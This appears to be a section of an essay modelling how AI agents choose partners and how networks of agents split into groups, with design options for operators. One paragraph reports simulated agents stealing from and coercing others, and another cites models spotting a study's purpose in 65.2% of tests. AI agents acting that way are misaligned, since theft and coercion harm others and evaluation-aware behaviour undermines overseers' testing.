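In a network with 50 agents of each of two types, an agent with 80 partners can have at most 49 of its own type, so at least 31 of the 80, or 39%, must be of the other type. This limit matters only when an agent has more partners than there are other agents of its type. On an open network with thousands of agents, an agent could still fill a long list with partners of its own type.

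Using a tie takes more tokens than keeping it, because agents have to write and read every message. Agent Q-Mix and ACTS both penalise this token use. On benchmark questions where communication hardly improved accuracy, 21.3% of the actions chosen in ACTS switched an agent off, compared with 4.2% on questions where it helped a lot. The pressure to save tokens may therefore lead to isolated agents as well as tight groups.

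At Edge Esmeralda, the agents used up a shared supply of credits, and people had more promising conversations available than they had time for. After one talk, four or five people messaged Vendrov to ask for a meeting, and arranging the meetings became a burden. When ties are plentiful but attention is scarce, an agent may have hundreds of varied partners and still exchange most of its messages with a few similar ones. A measure of integration should then count messages rather than ties. Ties that are easy to form make a complete split less likely but don't guarantee that much information crosses between groups.

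Agents can also form ties very quickly. For the connections that people accepted at Edge Esmeralda, the agents negotiated in a median of 4.9 seconds, while it took a median of 20 hours for both people to agree. In the model, the drift towards a core and a periphery takes hundreds of rounds. An agent that replaced all ten of its partners 300 times would need 3,000 new ties. Forming them one after another would take about four hours at the agents' speed and nearly seven years at the people's. The parameters and the final state would be the same at either speed, but at the agents' speed an operator would have much less time to intervene before the network settled.

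### Types that change or multiply

Asikainen and colleagues treat types as permanent, but an AI agent's role or persona can change with a new prompt, and an operator can replace its model overnight. In Dochkina's experiments, groups of eight agents used 5,006 different role names because they kept inventing new roles for new tasks. A network could hardly split into groups by role if each role lasts for a single task.

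Random changes of type have roughly the same effect as random ties. If an agent's type is redrawn at random, each of its ties has an even chance of joining two agents of the same type. Let *h* be the same-type share of the ties that agents choose, and let *f* be the share of all changes to ties that come from such redraws, with the rest coming from replacements. The network then settles at

*T* = (1 − *f*)*h* + *f*/2

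With *s* = 0.75 and half of all candidates coming through introductions, *T* was 0.82 when types were fixed. If one change in ten is a random redraw, *T* falls to about 0.77. The second figure is approximate because the calculation treats each tie separately, even though an agent that changes type affects all of its ties at once.

Other changes of type do not mix the network. If a provider upgrades all its agents together, they get a new label but stay linked to each other. If agents adopt the opinions or habits of their contacts, changes of type strengthen the division.

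Copying an agent can also strengthen a group. The copy has the same type as the original, and if it keeps the original's partner list, the two share every contact. A system that ranks candidates by shared contacts would then put each at the top of the other's candidates. An operator that made many copies could create a dense group of similar agents without any of them choosing a similar partner.

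Agents from the same model family can also behave differently in different populations. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a press article, describes simulated towns of ten agents run by the company Emergence AI. A town where every agent ran on Claude had no assaults, thefts or arson in 15 days, but in a town with four model families, agents running on Claude stole and coerced others. So model family may predict whom an agent is linked to, but not how it will act in a different population.

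Such simulations need careful interpretation. The same article reports a review of 576 AI social simulations, which found that models could identify the study's purpose in 65.2% of tests. When the reviewers reran five representative experiments with better controls, the group behaviour often disappeared or reversed.

### Agents that forget their partners

An agent that starts every task with an empty memory has no contacts it can ask for introductions, so *c* is zero until it forms new ties.

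Forgetting also limits amplification, which builds up over several rounds. In the earlier example, with *s* = 0.75 and half of all candidates coming through introductions, amplification raised the same-type share of ties from 75% to 82%. If agents forget their partners after every round, every new tie comes from a random candidate, so the share stays at 75%, the level the preference alone produces.

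Memory also lets ties strengthen with use, and this strengthening produced large groups in the simulations by Kumpula and colleagues. An agent that cannot recall which partners were helpful cannot keep going back to them.

Many agents have some form of memory, and they can also store information elsewhere. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents in the AI Village using online accounts to leave lessons and handover notes for later versions of themselves. One agent warned that outdated notes also mislead everyone else who reads them. A shared list of recommended partners could similarly keep sending new agents to the same group long after the reasons for choosing it had gone. Fragmentation therefore depends on what the whole system records, even if each agent forgets.

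### When difference is useful

People often enjoy the company of similar people for its own sake, but an agent working on a task may gain more from a partner that knows something different. Li and colleagues' results show how much this depends on the task. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one source, a single agent running on gpt-oss-120b answered 20.0% correctly and an ACTS team answered 46.7%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields, the single agent answered 42.4% correctly and the team 43.2%. The researchers conclude that communication helps only when agents contribute complementary evidence.

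In the model, seeking difference means *s* is below 1/2, which makes fragmentation less likely. Some agents chose complementary partners in the tests of partner choice. But *s* can be below 1/2 for one attribute and above it for another. The travel company's agent might look for a visa specialist because it is not one itself, and still prefer a specialist from its own model family. The network would then mix roles but still be divided by model family. The ACTS teams were an extreme case, because their members had different roles but identical models.

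Price could counteract agents' preference for partners from their own model family. In Dochkina's tests on complex tasks, DeepSeek v3.2 achieved 95% of the quality of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about a twenty-fourth of the cost. If agents chose partners by value for money, those from expensive families would often choose partners from cheaper ones. This would create ties between families, but it could also make one family the core of the network.

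### What an operator can set

An operator may be unable to change what its agents prefer, but it can often change which candidates they see. The table shows the effect of several designs when agents accept their own type three times as readily as the other type. In the last column, the system also assigns one new tie in ten at random, and agents cannot refuse it.

| Source of candidates | Integration | With a 10% floor |
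|---|---|---|
| Introductions only | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Half introductions, half random | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| The same, but agents ignore type when introduced | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Directory in random order | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Directory ranked by similar profiles, top hundredth | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| List with three different candidates for every similar one | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the operator decides who is introduced. To offset a preference of three to one, it has to suggest three dissimilar candidates for every similar one. Agents would then refuse about 63% of suggestions, compared with 50% for a balanced list, so each new tie would take longer to find. A balanced list, like a directory in random order, prevents introductions from adding to the sorting but leaves the original preference in place. Hiding labels such as the provider's name could reduce the preference itself.

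Ranking may be easier to change. An operator can rank agents by how well they fit the task and ignore their similarity to the searching agent. If the operator has to use similarity, it can draw candidates at random from a longer list. In the directory example, drawing from the top tenth instead of the top hundredth raises integration from 0.08 to 0.12.

A floor of random ties has the largest effect where agents would otherwise rely entirely on introductions, because it prevents the groups from losing all contact. Its effect partly depends on agents being unable to refuse these ties. In the earlier example, where agents could turn down the one random candidate in ten, integration was only about 0.05, compared with 0.13 here.

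Some learned schedulers already make random choices, but only during training. In Agent Q-Mix, agents pick every action at random at the start of training and 5% of actions at the end. Once deployed, they always pick the action with the highest estimated value. Keeping a little randomness after deployment would be a simple way to create a floor, though in Agent Q-Mix this would randomise the type of communication, not the partner.

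Requiring a minimum level of random pairing has drawbacks. Random partners are often less useful, and agents can accept a tie and then ignore it, so an operator should check whether messages pass between them. Timing also matters. When Piao and colleagues let camps form first, random pairing did little to break them up. Giving newcomers mixed first contacts would introduce some of the same variety earlier.

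Who can make these changes depends on the system. The travel company can require its own agents to consult a random qualified partner for one job in ten and compare the results with those from their usual partners. It can't control how a public directory ranks agents or which partners other firms' agents recommend. The directory's operator can change the ranking for everyone who uses it, but may never see the ties that agents form afterwards.
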